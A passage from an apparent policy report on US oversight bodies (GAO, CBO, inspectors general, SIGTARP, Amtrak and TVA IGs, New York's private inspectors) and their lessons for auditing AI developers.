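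The arrangement depended heavily on the NSA's cooperation. Much of the agency's work is foreign intelligence, and the President could have blocked a GAO lawsuit for those records by designating the activities as foreign intelligence. The team's work ended for lack of requests from Congress, not because of the NSA. At a Senate hearing in 2008, Walker said that the GAO still had space at the agency but did not use it because "we are not getting any requests." He did not want staff sitting there with nothing to do.

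After Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance, the Federation of American Scientists argued for reviving the arrangement. It thought that IGs focus on whether an agency obeys the law and that the NSA's internal compliance office reflects its director's priorities, while the GAO could examine systemic problems and alternative policies. This is plausible, but the memorandum is evidence that the GAO had access, not that its work produced results. The team's history shows that outside auditors can work inside a secret technical organisation for years under ordinary security rules. It also suggests that access is not enough, and that an evaluator working inside an AI developer would need someone outside who keeps asking for the findings.

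### The Yellow Book

Until the end of the Second World War, the GAO mostly checked whether individual payments were legal, using financial records that agencies sent it. It then stopped examining every transaction and began to review the agencies' own controls. An auditor of an AI developer would have to make a similar choice, because nobody could read everything a widely used model produces.

Reviewing controls takes more judgement than checking vouchers, so auditors need standards to guide them. The GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, covers auditors' qualifications, the quality control of their work and the contents of their reports. Auditors of federal, state and local programmes use it. The GAO revises it after consulting the public and an advisory council. The current edition applies to performance audits (audits of how well a programme works) that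 begin on or after 15 December 2025.

The standards require auditors to be independent and to look for threats to their independence before they accept a job. One threat is self-review, which also arises when an IG helps run a programme. Others include financial interests, long familiarity with the people under audit, and pressure from outside the audit team to change a conclusion. If safeguards cannot reduce a threat to an acceptable level, the auditors should normally turn the work down.

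The Yellow Book also breaks a finding into four elements. In an audit of hospital waiting times, the *criterion* might be a target of 20 days, the *condition* an actual wait of 45 days, the *cause* a shortage of scheduling staff, and the *effect* late treatment. Not every audit needs all four, but the scheme makes it harder to present an impression as a finding. It would also quickly show where AI auditing is weak, because a test can establish the condition, for instance that a model helps with a dangerous request one time in a hundred, even if nobody has agreed on the criterion.

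### Keeping track of recommendations

The GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal 2025. It generally checks on each open recommendation at least once a year and posts its status in a public database. It also identifies the recommendations that most deserve an agency head's attention, for example because they could save large sums or end serious mismanagement. In fiscal 2025 it sent letters about these to the heads of 31 departments and agencies, and for the first time it also wrote to some chief financial and information officers.

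Agencies had implemented 77 per cent of GAO's past recommendations, against a target of 80 per cent. The figure was 70 per cent the year before, but most or all of the increase may be due to a change in 2025, when GAO began giving agencies five years to act before counting, instead of four.

The GAO cannot order agencies to do anything, so they can ignore its recommendations. *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office for the Twenty-First Century* (2025), a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, counts more than 5,200 open recommendations and says that agencies routinely ignore at least a quarter of what the GAO recommends. "Ignore" is too strong, since an agency may have partly carried out a recommendation that is still open.

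### Why the GAO may not give orders

In 1985 Congress tried to give the Comptroller General the power to dictate spending cuts to the President. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a falling ceiling on the federal deficit. Each year the White House budget office and the CBO would estimate the deficit and, if it would exceed the ceiling, calculate the cuts needed in each programme. The Comptroller General would review their figures and report the required cuts to the President, who had to order exactly those cuts. Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the Act, challenged it in court.

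The Supreme Court struck down this procedure in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger's argument had three steps:

- An officer whom Congress can remove is under Congress's control. Grounds such as "inefficiency" and "neglect of duty" are broad enough to cover almost any disagreement.
- Deciding what cuts the Act required meant interpreting a law and applying it to the facts, which is what executing a law consists of.
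- The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws but not to execute them, so Congress may not hand their execution to an officer it controls.

Burger relied on the possibility that Congress could remove Bowsher, so he did not need to show that Bowsher had ever yielded to Congress. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought this formalistic, given how hard it is to remove anyone by joint resolution. Justice Harry Blackmun, also dissenting, would have kept the new Act and, if necessary, struck down the 1921 removal provision.

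Burger's view is the law, though White seems right about the practical danger. The GAO may investigate, report and recommend because Congress needs information to legislate, but it may not carry out a law. An AI auditor who works for Congress would therefore have to rely on persuasion. A federal auditor with the power to halt the release of an AI model would have to be in the executive branch, where Congress could remove the official only by impeachment.

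### When a President withholds money

The GAO comes closest to enforcing a law in disputes over impoundment. Under the 1974 Act, a President who wants to cancel spending must send Congress a special message and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not pass a law cancelling the spending, the President must release the money.

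The Comptroller General reviews these messages and tells Congress if the President has withheld money without sending one or has described a delay or a cancellation incorrectly. If the administration still withholds money it should release, the Comptroller General may sue after notifying Congress and waiting 25 days of session. Comptroller General Elmer Staats sued over housing subsidies in 1975, but the case ended without a ruling because the administration released the funds.

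*Bowsher* and *Walker* both cast doubt on this power. A President's lawyers could argue that suing to enforce a spending law is part of executing it, and that the Comptroller General suffers no injury when someone else doesn't receive a grant. Yet the power may matter more than ever. Rosenberg (2026) notes in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that only the GAO may have standing to sue over violations of the Act. If so, everyone who loses money to an unlawful impoundment depends on the Comptroller General's willingness to sue. The GAO has so far not sued the Trump administration despite finding repeated violations.

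### The CBO supplies a second set of numbers

The CBO only gives Congress figures to compare with the administration's. It does not audit anyone, look for fraud, check whether an agency obeyed the law or recommend policies.

The 2025 tax and spending law illustrates how the two offices' work differs. The GAO says its work contributed to the law's new limits on states' use of taxes on health care providers to finance their share of Medicaid. It cites the CBO's estimate that those limits would save $191 billion over ten years.

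The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint the CBO's director for a four-year term, after considering recommendations from the two chambers' budget committees. By law, they must choose without regard to party, and they may reappoint a director. This arrangement protects the director well from the President but hardly at all from Congress, where either chamber can remove the director by simple resolution, without showing any of the causes required to remove the Comptroller General.

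The CBO has fewer than 300 staff, less than a tenth of the GAO's 3,556. Its analysts start from a baseline, a projection of federal spending and revenue over the next decade if current laws stay the same. They then estimate how a bill would change that projection. For a bill to subsidise insurance, for example, they estimate how many people would sign up, what their cover would cost, and how many employers would drop their own plans. The CBO produces estimates for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, though another congressional body, the Joint Committee on Taxation, makes most of the tax estimates.

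Much of the CBO's data comes from the executive branch. The director may request information directly from agencies, which must provide it unless another law forbids disclosure, but the CBO cannot subpoena them and has no procedure like the GAO's for taking them to court. The CBO is therefore more independent in its assumptions and methods than in its facts. If an agency's records are wrong, the CBO's estimate may be wrong too, and finding errors in the records is an auditor's job. A similar office for AI would have the same problem if it had to rely on developers' data.

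The CBO cannot prove that a forecast is right when it makes one, so it tries to earn trust by publishing the reasoning behind its major estimates, documenting its models and releasing the computer code for some of them. It also checks its old forecasts against what happened, and compares its errors with those of the administration and private forecasters. Its economic forecasts have been about as accurate as theirs, and all of them have tended to miss recessions. Congress therefore gains little accuracy from the CBO, but it gets a forecaster with less reason to slant its results and a published record that would make persistent slanting easier to spot.

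President Clinton's administration calculated that its health care plan would reduce federal deficits by nearly $60 billion between 1995 and 2000. In February 1994 the CBO estimated that the plan would increase them by more than $70 billion over the same period, a difference of about $130 billion. Much of the difference came from the CBO expecting higher insurance premiums than the administration did, which would make the plan's subsidies more expensive. The CBO agreed with the administration that the plan would eventually slow the growth of national health spending.

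The CBO also concluded that the federal budget should include the premiums that employers and individuals would have to pay, because the government would be compelling the payments. The administration had wanted to exclude most of these premiums. Including them made the plan look much more like a large expansion of government. The CBO's director, Robert Reischauer, owed his job to Democratic congressional leaders and was reporting to a Democratic Congress on a Democratic President's most important domestic proposal.

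## How well have the watchdogs worked, and what happened when presidents resisted them?

One awkward estimate does not show that the watchdogs usually work. The GAO and the IGs measure their effectiveness mostly in dollars. For fiscal 2025, according to the Niskanen Center, the GAO reported $62.7 billion in savings, or $68 for every dollar of its budget. The IGs together reported $65.6 billion in potential savings, or $17 for every dollar. If these figures could be taken at face value, they would justify doubling both budgets immediately.

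### Where the savings figures come from

Much of the IGs' total is money that agencies could save if they followed the IGs' advice. Shuppy and Moller (2025), in *Fraud Watchdogs*, split the $71.1 billion that IGs reported for fiscal 2024 into $52.7 billion from audit recommendations and $18.4 billion from investigations. Agencies can reject the recommendations, and the investigations figure includes money that people owed but had not yet paid. The IGs' offices received about $3.9 billion that year, so counting only the investigations would cut the return from $18 per dollar to less than $5, which is still a good return.

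In March 2026, for example, the IG at the Department of Health and Human Services reported that a Medicare contractor had received over $4 million too much in 2018 and 2019. The contractor disagreed with the recommendation to repay it. The Niskanen Center thinks taxpayers will probably never get the money back.

The GAO's figure has a different weakness. Savings often follow from a law that Congress passed for several reasons, so somebody has to decide how much of the credit belongs to the GAO. Its work may well have contributed to the 2025 limits on Medicaid provider taxes, but Congress's need for money to offset tax cuts presumably did too.

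Lips (2026), in *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition*, wants the GAO to publish its estimates in full so that a third party such as the CBO can check them. Lips also notes that the GAO's return has fallen below its ten-year average of $116 per dollar, and takes this as a sign of drift. That may be right, but the ratio depends on when Congress passes large laws, so it could fall for reasons unrelated to the auditors.

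Lips wants the GAO to do more. Its annual reports on duplicated programmes are some of its most valuable work, and the GAO credits them with about $725 billion in benefits since 2011. According to former staff of Senator Tom Coburn, the GAO did not want to write these reports until Coburn got Congress to require them.

The share of recommendations that agencies adopt, 77 per cent for the GAO, can be measured without putting a dollar value on each one, but it gives a trivial fix the same weight as an important one. Single cases are sometimes more convincing, and they can show benefits that are hard to express in dollars. In 2014 the VA's IG found that 27 per cent of calls to a hotline for homeless veterans went to an answering machine, and that thousands of callers never heard back from a counsellor. The VA reportedly got rid of the machine and rearranged shifts to cover the busiest hours.

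### Do IGs count the wrong things?

Critics say IGs focus too much on whether an agency followed procedure and how much it produced, and too little on whether it achieved anything. The Congressional Research Service repeats an example from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit: an auditor can count the people who attend job training, or those who then get a job and keep it. The law encourages the easier count by requiring IGs' twice-yearly reports to include figures such as the value of the costs they have disallowed.

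The Niskanen Center retells a case in which a patient with a broken foot drove to a VA hospital and phoned from ten feet outside the door to ask for help getting in. An employee told the patient to call the emergency number and pay for transport. That answer was correct under hospital policy, so a compliance audit would have found nothing wrong, even though the hospital had failed the patient. An auditor who checked only whether an AI developer had followed its own safety policy could miss the same kind of failure.

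The charge is fair as a general tendency, but it does not apply to every office. In 2018 the Labor Department's IG examined whether Job Corps, a training programme for young people, had placed participants in meaningful jobs related to their training, and concluded that the programme could not demonstrate that it had. Some offices are also trying to report sooner. The Justice Department's IG is monitoring how the Bureau of Prisons spends $5 billion from the 2025 tax and spending law while the money is still going out.

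Defenders of the watchdogs reply that the most important effects never appear in the statistics. The Niskanen Center argues that oversight changes what managers pay attention to, and that this in turn changes an agency's culture. The 3,675 criminal prosecutions resulting from IG investigations in fiscal 2024 must have discouraged some other people from cheating, but nobody can count frauds that never happened. This defence is probably true, but defenders of a watchdog that deterred nobody could say the same. An auditor of AI developers would also have difficulty proving its value, because its greatest success might be preventing an accident.

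### Reagan took five of them back

IGs could have little deterrent effect if the people they embarrass can dismiss them quietly. On his first day in office in January 1981, President Reagan dismissed every presidentially appointed IG. Congress did not yet require advance notice, but members of both parties protested, and the senior Republican on the House committee responsible for government operations called the dismissals a "mistake". By the end of March, Reagan had reappointed five of them, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. For the next four decades, no new President began a term by removing IGs.

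In 2020 President Trump removed two permanent IGs and three acting ones, and this time none of the five was reinstated. Critics believed he was punishing them for unwelcome reports or trying to stop investigations, and Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, called the removals a "threat to accountable democracy". Trump had also asserted that a new special IG for pandemic spending could not report obstruction to Congress without "presidential supervision". Congress responded with the stricter removal rules of 2022, and President Biden removed the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board under those rules in 2024.

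### January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed more than a dozen IGs with a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Early reports put the number at 17. The Congressional Research Service now counts 18 removals early in the term, all without the 30 days' notice the law requires. Eleven of the 13 IGs in Cabinet departments lost their posts. Trump told reporters he did not know them and called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do".

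The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that Trump removed IGs to retaliate against them or head off investigations. One author of the analysis worked in President Biden's budget office, so the argument needs checking against the facts it relies on. The most telling fact is that Trump kept the Department of Homeland Security's IG, even though a panel of fellow IGs had found in 2024 that this IG had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct. A president clearing out bad IGs would have started with him. This undermines the claim that Trump was removing poor performers, but it does not establish why he removed the others.

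The evidence of retaliation is stronger in some later cases. In February 2025 the IG of the Agency for International Development reported that staff cuts and a freeze on aid had left oversight of humanitarian assistance "largely non-operational". President Trump dismissed him the next day. In June the acting IG at the Department of Education, René Rocque, told Congress that officials were denying or delaying her office's requests for documents and interviews. Trump replaced her less than two weeks later. He wrote to Congress that new leadership would better reflect his administration's "changed priorities". Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* points out that an IG is not supposed to reflect an administration's priorities.

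### Why the judge did not reinstate them

Eight of the dismissed IGs sued on 12 February 2025. They argued that the President had broken the Inspector General Act by giving Congress no notice and giving no case-specific reasons. Another former IG, Eric Soskin of the Department of Transportation, took the President's side. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, filed a brief in support of Soskin, arguing that the Constitution lets the President remove such officials at will.

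Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025. She thought it "obvious" that the President had violated the Act, but she refused to put the IGs back in office. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, her reasoning went roughly as follows:

- A court will order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or another ordinary legal remedy cannot put right.
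- The Act does not give IGs a right to keep their jobs. It gives them, at most, another 30 days in office while Congress considers the President's reasons.
- Losing 30 days of work is not irreparable harm, and if the court reinstated the IGs, the President could send the notice and lawfully remove them a month later.

During the case, Reyes had also suggested that the IGs might spend those 30 days on administrative leave. The 2022 amendments were meant to make that difficult, so this part of the reasoning seems weaker. The rest is hard to fault on the law as Congress wrote it, because a right to a month's delay protects an IG for only about a month. Reyes wrote that the IGs may have "deserved better from their government".

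Although the Congressional Research Service describes this as a ruling at the preliminary stage, the docket shows that Reyes treated the request as one for a permanent injunction. The IGs have therefore lost their best chance of returning to office unless a higher court disagrees, and the docket listed no appeal as of late July 2026. The remaining claim is for remedies such as back pay. Reyes put it on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the President's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. After that ruling, in July 2026, she told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the case without a trial.

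### What a notice rule can do

The law protecting inspectors general (IGs) was stricter in 2025 than in 1981, but the willingness to defend it had weakened. In 1981, Reagan was free to dismiss IGs without warning, yet political pressure made him take some of them back. In 2025, Trump was legally required to warn Congress and give detailed reasons for dismissing IGs. He ignored that requirement and took none of them back.

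In 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to the President to point out that he had not given the required notice or reasons. But the Senate considered his nominees for some of the posts while the dismissed IGs were still in court, and by October it had confirmed two new IGs. It could have refused to consider any nominees until the President complied. Congress also controls funding, and it has used that power to help an IG before. When the Department of Commerce threatened to withhold records from its IG, Congress used the funding of the department's general counsel to force the department to hand them over.

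A notice rule therefore makes it harder to remove a watchdog only if someone outside is willing to act on the notice, or on the failure to give it. Suppose an AI developer had to tell a regulator 30 days before dismissing its auditor. The rule would do little if the regulator did nothing in that time, and if the developer gave no notice, a court might well decide that the auditor had lost only a month's pay.

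### The council's money

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) weakened all the IGs when it withheld their council's funds in September 2025. The council effectively shut down for more than a month. An OMB spokesperson said the IGs had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public", but offered no evidence.

This time Republicans with power over the budget objected. Grassley and Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate's appropriations committee, warned OMB in a letter that important work against waste and fraud would stop. OMB made money available in November, though the letter may not have been the only reason. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* describes the council's later funding as severely constrained. In July 2026 House Republicans introduced a bill to abolish the council.

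### Empty posts, smaller staffs, fewer reports

CREW, a watchdog group that has been sharply critical of Trump, reported that 55 per cent of presidentially appointed IG posts were vacant at the end of 2025. Acting IGs usually run such offices, and people disagree about how much that matters. The IGs' council told Senate leaders in 2016 that a permanent IG can do more to set new policies and will inevitably seem more independent. When the GAO surveyed IGs and their employees for a 2018 report, some said that acting IGs have the same legal powers, must meet the same standards and are mostly career staff who value their independence. These answers are insiders' opinions and don't measure the work of acting IGs.

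The survey also dates from a time when an acting IG who upset an agency had less to fear. Rocque was an acting IG when she complained to Congress. In November 2025 the President reportedly removed the acting IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency for trying to give information to Congress and prosecutors. At the Social Security Administration, a whistleblower alleged that the acting IG had an informal policy of not contradicting the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that in the administration's first nine months, few IGs published investigations of its alleged misconduct. Thorough investigations often take longer than that, so the small number may not mean that IGs were holding back, and the IG for tax administration did publish critical reports on dismissals at the IRS.

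Later, more reliable figures come from the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), which compared the output of IG offices in Cabinet departments in the first half of fiscal 2026 with their average for 2020 to 2024.

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Audit reports, average department | down 15% |
| Investigative reports, average department | down 25% |
| Audit reports, Education | down 66% |
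| Investigative reports, Housing and Urban Development | down 59% |
| Staff, average department, December 2024 to May 2026 | down 19% |

Counting reports gives a review of one clinic the same weight as a review of a whole department, as the Partnership admits. A government shutdown also took up 43 days of that half-year, nearly a quarter of it, and could explain a good part of the average fall. It cannot easily explain the differences between departments, because they all went through it. The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff (Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development) also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, each more than half. With only three offices, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it makes sense because IGs can choose which investigations to open and would presumably cut investigations first.

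Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reported that the administration's proposal would leave Cabinet IG offices with 12 per cent less on average than in fiscal 2024. Congress had, on average, declined to make such cuts. The offices still lost staff because government-wide hiring freezes and offers to resign applied to them too, which shows that a separate budget does not protect a watchdog that cannot use it to hire people.

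Some IG offices now also have political appointees in management positions below the IG, which the Congressional Research Service calls a marked departure from past practice.

### The GAO against the White House

The President could not dismiss the head of the GAO. Instead, OMB disputed the GAO's repeated findings that the administration had broken the impoundment law. OMB's director, Russell Vought, said the GAO was "something that shouldn't exist", and OMB told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all with GAO". OMB also stopped publishing budget data that would have helped Congress and the GAO check spending, until lawsuits forced it to resume.

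The GAO also came under pressure from the House, even though it works for Congress. House appropriators proposed to cut its direct funding for fiscal 2026 by 49 per cent and to bar it from suing over impoundments without specific authorisation from Congress. Senate appropriators wanted to keep its funding flat. The Senate's figure seems to have prevailed. MeriTalk reported that the GAO's $860 million request for fiscal 2027 was 5.9 per cent above its 2026 funding, which puts the 2026 amount at about $812 million, the same as in 2025.

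Members of both parties have recently urged the GAO to sue, according to Rosenberg. The GAO has reason to hesitate after Walker's defeat in the Cheney case, since another loss could establish that nobody can enforce the impoundment law in court. But if the GAO never sues, OMB has little reason to worry about its findings.

### Who leads the GAO now

Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended on 29 December 2025. Orice Williams Brown, previously the GAO's chief operating officer, became acting head the next day and holds all the powers of the office until the Senate confirms a successor.

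On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at OMB. He would move to the GAO from OMB, which disputes the GAO's impoundment findings. By law, the holder of his current post is also executive chair of the IGs' council. At a Senate hearing three days later, Ueland promised to oversee the administration and said "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*).

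Democrats accused Republicans of rushing the nomination through before they lose control of Congress. The bipartisan commission did not meet this time. Democratic aides say the Republican staff of the responsible Senate committee asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until eight the next morning. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had sent separate lists last time too. That is true, but Krawzak points out that last time the commission had first met, advertised the job and interviewed some 20 people. Walker, the former Comptroller General, warned that skipping the process would damage the credibility of whoever got the post.

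On 1 December, Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* that the committee had approved Ueland. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping the nomination out of a group that the Senate planned to confirm in a single vote.

If the Senate confirms Ueland, the next President will not be able to dismiss him, and Congress would find it difficult to do so. A long, secure term protects a partisan auditor as well as a fair one, so the choice of person matters more.

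### Would IGs be safer in Congress?

A Just Security article proposes moving the IGs from the executive branch to the legislative branch, where the President could no longer dismiss them in a two-sentence email. An IG's main job is to find out how agencies are carrying out the law and tell Congress, which is much the same as what the GAO does. Congress set a precedent in 1921, when it moved the auditing of public money from the Treasury to the GAO because it did not want the executive to audit itself. The IGs could form a single new agency, or the GAO could coordinate them.

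The article acknowledges that moving the IGs would have drawbacks. IGs can now search an agency's computer systems directly, whereas outsiders must ask for records and wait to receive them. Many IG investigators also carry out searches and make arrests, which are executive powers that officers removable by Congress may not exercise under *Bowsher v. Synar*. Congress could perhaps move only the auditors, but that would undo one of the main reforms of 1976, which put auditors and investigators under one official at HEW so that they would share what they knew. It is also unclear who could appoint the new IGs, because no court has decided whether an IG has enough authority to count as an officer under the Constitution's Appointments Clause.

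The GAO's recent history suggests a further objection to moving the IGs into Congress. The GAO already belongs to Congress, yet OMB told agencies that they need not cooperate with it, one chamber's appropriators tried to halve its funding, and the President has chosen one of his own budget officials to run it. Moving the IGs would protect them from a President acting alone, but it would protect them much less when the President's party also controls Congress and prefers not to quarrel with him.

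## Has an inspector general ever been put inside or over a private company?

Congress has put IGs inside companies that the federal government owns or subsidises, and over banks that took federal money. New York has made building contractors hire private inspectors. Nobody appears to have put an IG in an ordinary private company that was seeking nothing from the government. Congress came a little closer in 2014, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, it let the Transportation Department's IG oversee the authority that runs Washington's airports, which is a public body but not a federal one.

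In each case the company let the inspector in because it would have lost something by refusing.

### Amtrak's lawyers read the documents first

Amtrak is a corporation, but taxpayers own all its preferred stock, the President appoints its board and Congress subsidises its trains. The chair of the board appointed Amtrak's first inspector general, Fred Weiderhold, in January 1989. His office received its money through Amtrak, and the law gave him access to all of Amtrak's records.

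From late 2002 to September 2006, more than 200 conductors and 160 on-board staff resigned or lost their jobs for pocketing Amtrak's revenue, partly because of the inspector general's office's work. The office's relations with management soured over legal bills. In a joint review with the Transportation Department, the IG questioned over $100 million that Amtrak had paid to outside law firms and found that Amtrak had not enforced its own billing guidelines.

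The main source for what followed is *The Removal of the Inspector General for The National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (2010), by the Republican staff of the Senate Finance Committee and House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. In April 2007 Amtrak's general counsel, Eleanor Acheson, asked Weiderhold to sign a protocol requiring the IG's staff to send document requests through her and get her department's approval before issuing any report, even a criminal report to the Justice Department. Weiderhold objected, and Justice Department lawyers took his side. The chairman of the board ordered him to sign anyway, and he did in October, believing he would otherwise lose his job.

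The protocol soon slowed an investigation of tax-driven deals in which Amtrak had sold more than 600 passenger cars and leased them back. The IG's staff asked for some documents on 23 December 2008 and did not have all of them until 3 March. Witnesses who brought documents to interviews would not hand them over until the Law Department had cleared them. When the IG subpoenaed an outside financial adviser, Babcock & Brown, Acheson told the firm's lawyer to send the papers to her first. Seven months later the firm still had not produced everything, and Amtrak had paid more than $86,000 of the firm's legal costs for resisting the IG.

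Management also interfered with the office's staff and money. Three days before a new chief investigator was due to start, Amtrak withdrew the job offer at its president's direction. Congress had set aside about $5 million for the IG to watch how Amtrak spent $1.3 billion of stimulus money in 2009, but Amtrak made the office request the $5 million from the finance and legal officials it was supposed to be watching. It took about nine months for the office to get the money paid to it directly.

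Weiderhold hired a law firm, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, to judge whether all this broke the Inspector General Act. The firm's report, delivered on 18 June 2009, concluded that it did. When Weiderhold went to brief the board on another matter that afternoon, the new chairman, Thomas Carper, gave him 24 hours to choose between retiring and being removed "for cause". He signed a severance agreement worth about $283,000 the same day. The board had drafted the required 30-day notice to Congress but never sent it, because the IG had officially retired. The agreement barred him from discussing his departure, even with Congress, without Amtrak's approval, until committee staff got that part changed in July.

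Weiderhold gave a milder account at the time in an article posted by the rail union BLET, calling his departure a retirement and saying he had been "ready to move on anyway". His account is weak evidence because he had just signed an agreement restricting what he could say about leaving. Republicans wrote the report under a Democratic administration, but members of both parties were concerned about Amtrak. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Towns, Ranking Member Issa Call for Replacement of Amtrak's Interim IG* records the committee's leaders from both parties objecting to the board's choice of interim IG, who was Amtrak's vice president for human resources. She planned to return to that job, and the briefing that the board had cut short was about her department.

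Congress ended the dispute by withholding money from Amtrak. Willkie, the firm Weiderhold had hired, explains in *New Law Provides Remedy for Amtrak Office of Inspector General* (2010) that a December 2009 law held back part of Amtrak's $563 million operating subsidy until Amtrak agreed on working rules with its IG and an IG from another agency certified that the rules met "the letter and the spirit" of the Act. Amtrak's chairman approved new rules in less than three months. The next IG stopped the Law Department from reading documents in advance and moved the office's email to its own server. An auditor inside an AI developer would presumably also start out using the company's email.

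### The Tennessee Valley Authority's trust and its coal ash

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned power company. Until 2000, its three-member board appointed its inspector general and could fire him. By the summer of 1999, two seats were empty, and the chairman, Craven Crowell, was the only member left. The inspector general, George Prosser, had audited a $30 million trust that Crowell had created and controlled with TVA's money, and the money had gone back to TVA.

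Crowell wanted a private firm to review Prosser's office. Prosser came to believe this was illegal and sent a seven-day letter accusing Crowell of harassment. Crowell told the press that Prosser had abused a company credit card, and later put him on paid leave. In *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1999), GAO found no misuse of the card in the period it examined closely, and thought Crowell's actions could be seen as an attempt to undermine the IG's independence. Prosser admitted that his closeness to management and attendance at its social functions could have made people doubt him. The next year, Congress gave the President the power to appoint the IG. TVA now "has no say" in the IG's pay, according to TVA OIG's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

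The reformed office later handled a case unusually close to what an AI auditor might face. On 22 December 2008 a dike failed at TVA's Kingston power plant, releasing about 5.4 million cubic yards of coal ash onto nearby land and into a river. TVA's chief executive had the company's lawyers commission an engineering firm to find the cause. The IG hired different engineers to check the firm's findings. They thought the firm had put too much weight on one weak layer, known as "slimes", and that other factors may have mattered as much or more.

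TVA OIG's *Review of Kingston Fossil Plant Ash Spill Root Cause Study* concluded that management had run the inquiry into the spill to preserve "a litigation strategy" and had chosen not to disclose management practices that may have contributed to it. TVA might have prevented the spill if it had acted on earlier warnings, including, according to *TVA Inspector General Testifies at Coal Ash Trial*, an engineer's memo from 1985. TVA had run a formal process for identifying its main risks since 1999 but had never listed the ash ponds among them.

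The IG briefed the board on 14 July 2009, and a week later management publicly acknowledged many of the failures. The board had released its own commissioned report at the same meeting, so the acknowledgment cannot be credited to the IG alone. Still, an IG with a budget for outside engineers had challenged a company's technical explanation of its own accident, and the company changed its account. AI developers also investigate their own incidents, often while facing possible lawsuits.

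### Banks that took the bailout

In October 2008 Congress authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to rescue the financial system, and created a special IG for the programme, known as SIGTARP. The President appointed the IG with the Senate's consent, and Congress funded the office. The IG was formally responsible for auditing a Treasury programme, but the money was going to private companies, so the audits had to extend to them.

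The first SIGTARP, Neil Barofsky, took office after the earliest deals and worked to get better terms into later ones. He told the Senate in *Statement of Neil Barofsky* (Barofsky, 2009) that the agreements for three later programmes, covering about $484 billion, expressly acknowledged SIGTARP's and the GAO's authority to oversee them. Companies also had to set up internal controls for many of the main conditions and certify that they were complying, with criminal penalties for lying.

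In February 2009 Barofsky wrote to all 364 companies that had received money by the end of January, asking what they had done with it. Some had complained that nobody could trace particular dollars through a bank. Every one of them answered. SIGTARP (2009) analysed the replies of the 360 recipients in the main bank programme:

| Reported use of the money | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Lending | 83% |
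| Capital cushion or other reserves | 43% |
| Investments | 31% |
| Repaying debt | 14% |
| Buying other banks | 4% |

The auditors did not verify these answers, and most banks did not say how much extra they had lent. The survey therefore showed that banks could account for the money, but not that the bailout had increased lending. SIGTARP recommended that the Treasury require regular reports from the banks, but the Treasury disagreed.

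SIGTARP's criminal work lasted much longer. By the end of 2023, according to SIGTARP's *Letter from the Special Inspector General*, its investigations had led to:

- more than $11.4 billion in recoveries
- prosecutions of 476 defendants, 328 of whom went to prison
- enforcement actions against 25 companies and other entities, including many of the largest financial institutions.

In 2020 SIGTARP put its return at 31 times its cost, but other agencies share the credit. The U.S. Treasury's *Special Inspector General for TARP* shows that between 75 and 90 per cent of SIGTARP's cases in fiscal 2020 to 2022 were joint investigations. Only 75 of the people sent to prison were bankers. Many of the rest had committed smaller frauds peripheral to the programme, such as cheating homeowners seeking mortgage relief.

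Some critics worried that this scrutiny would scare banks away from TARP. Barofsky replied that if a bank stayed out because it would not disclose what it did with public money, taxpayers would be better off. His argument works when the aim is to protect public money, but not for AI, where an auditor is meant to protect the public from the company's product. A developer that turned down federal money to avoid an auditor might be the one that most needed auditing.

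### New York makes contractors hire their own inspectors

In December 1989, New York State's Organized Crime Task Force published a report describing New York City's construction industry as dominated by corruption and racketeering. It proposed inspectors who would work inside companies without being on the public payroll. A contractor would have to hire an independent private sector inspector general (IPSIG), a private firm with legal, auditing and investigative skills. The Federal Bar Association's *The Role of Independent Private Sector Monitors in Federal Contracts* (2011) credits the design to Ronald Goldstock, the task force's director.

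The School Construction Authority, which had $4.3 billion to repair and build the city's schools, tried the idea early. Its IG, Thomas Thacher, had supervised the task force's report. *Combatting Corruption and Racketeering* (Thacher 1995) describes two cases.

In 1991 the E.W. Howell Company submitted the lowest bid to build a school in Queens, at $32 million. Thacher's office then learned that prosecutors were investigating the company and might charge two of its former principals with fraud. Hiring the next bidder would have cost the authority up to $2.5 million more. Howell had new owners, so Thacher let it have the contract on the condition that it hire a monitor from the IG's list at its own expense, open all its books to the monitor and adopt a code of ethics. The monitor would report its findings to Thacher.

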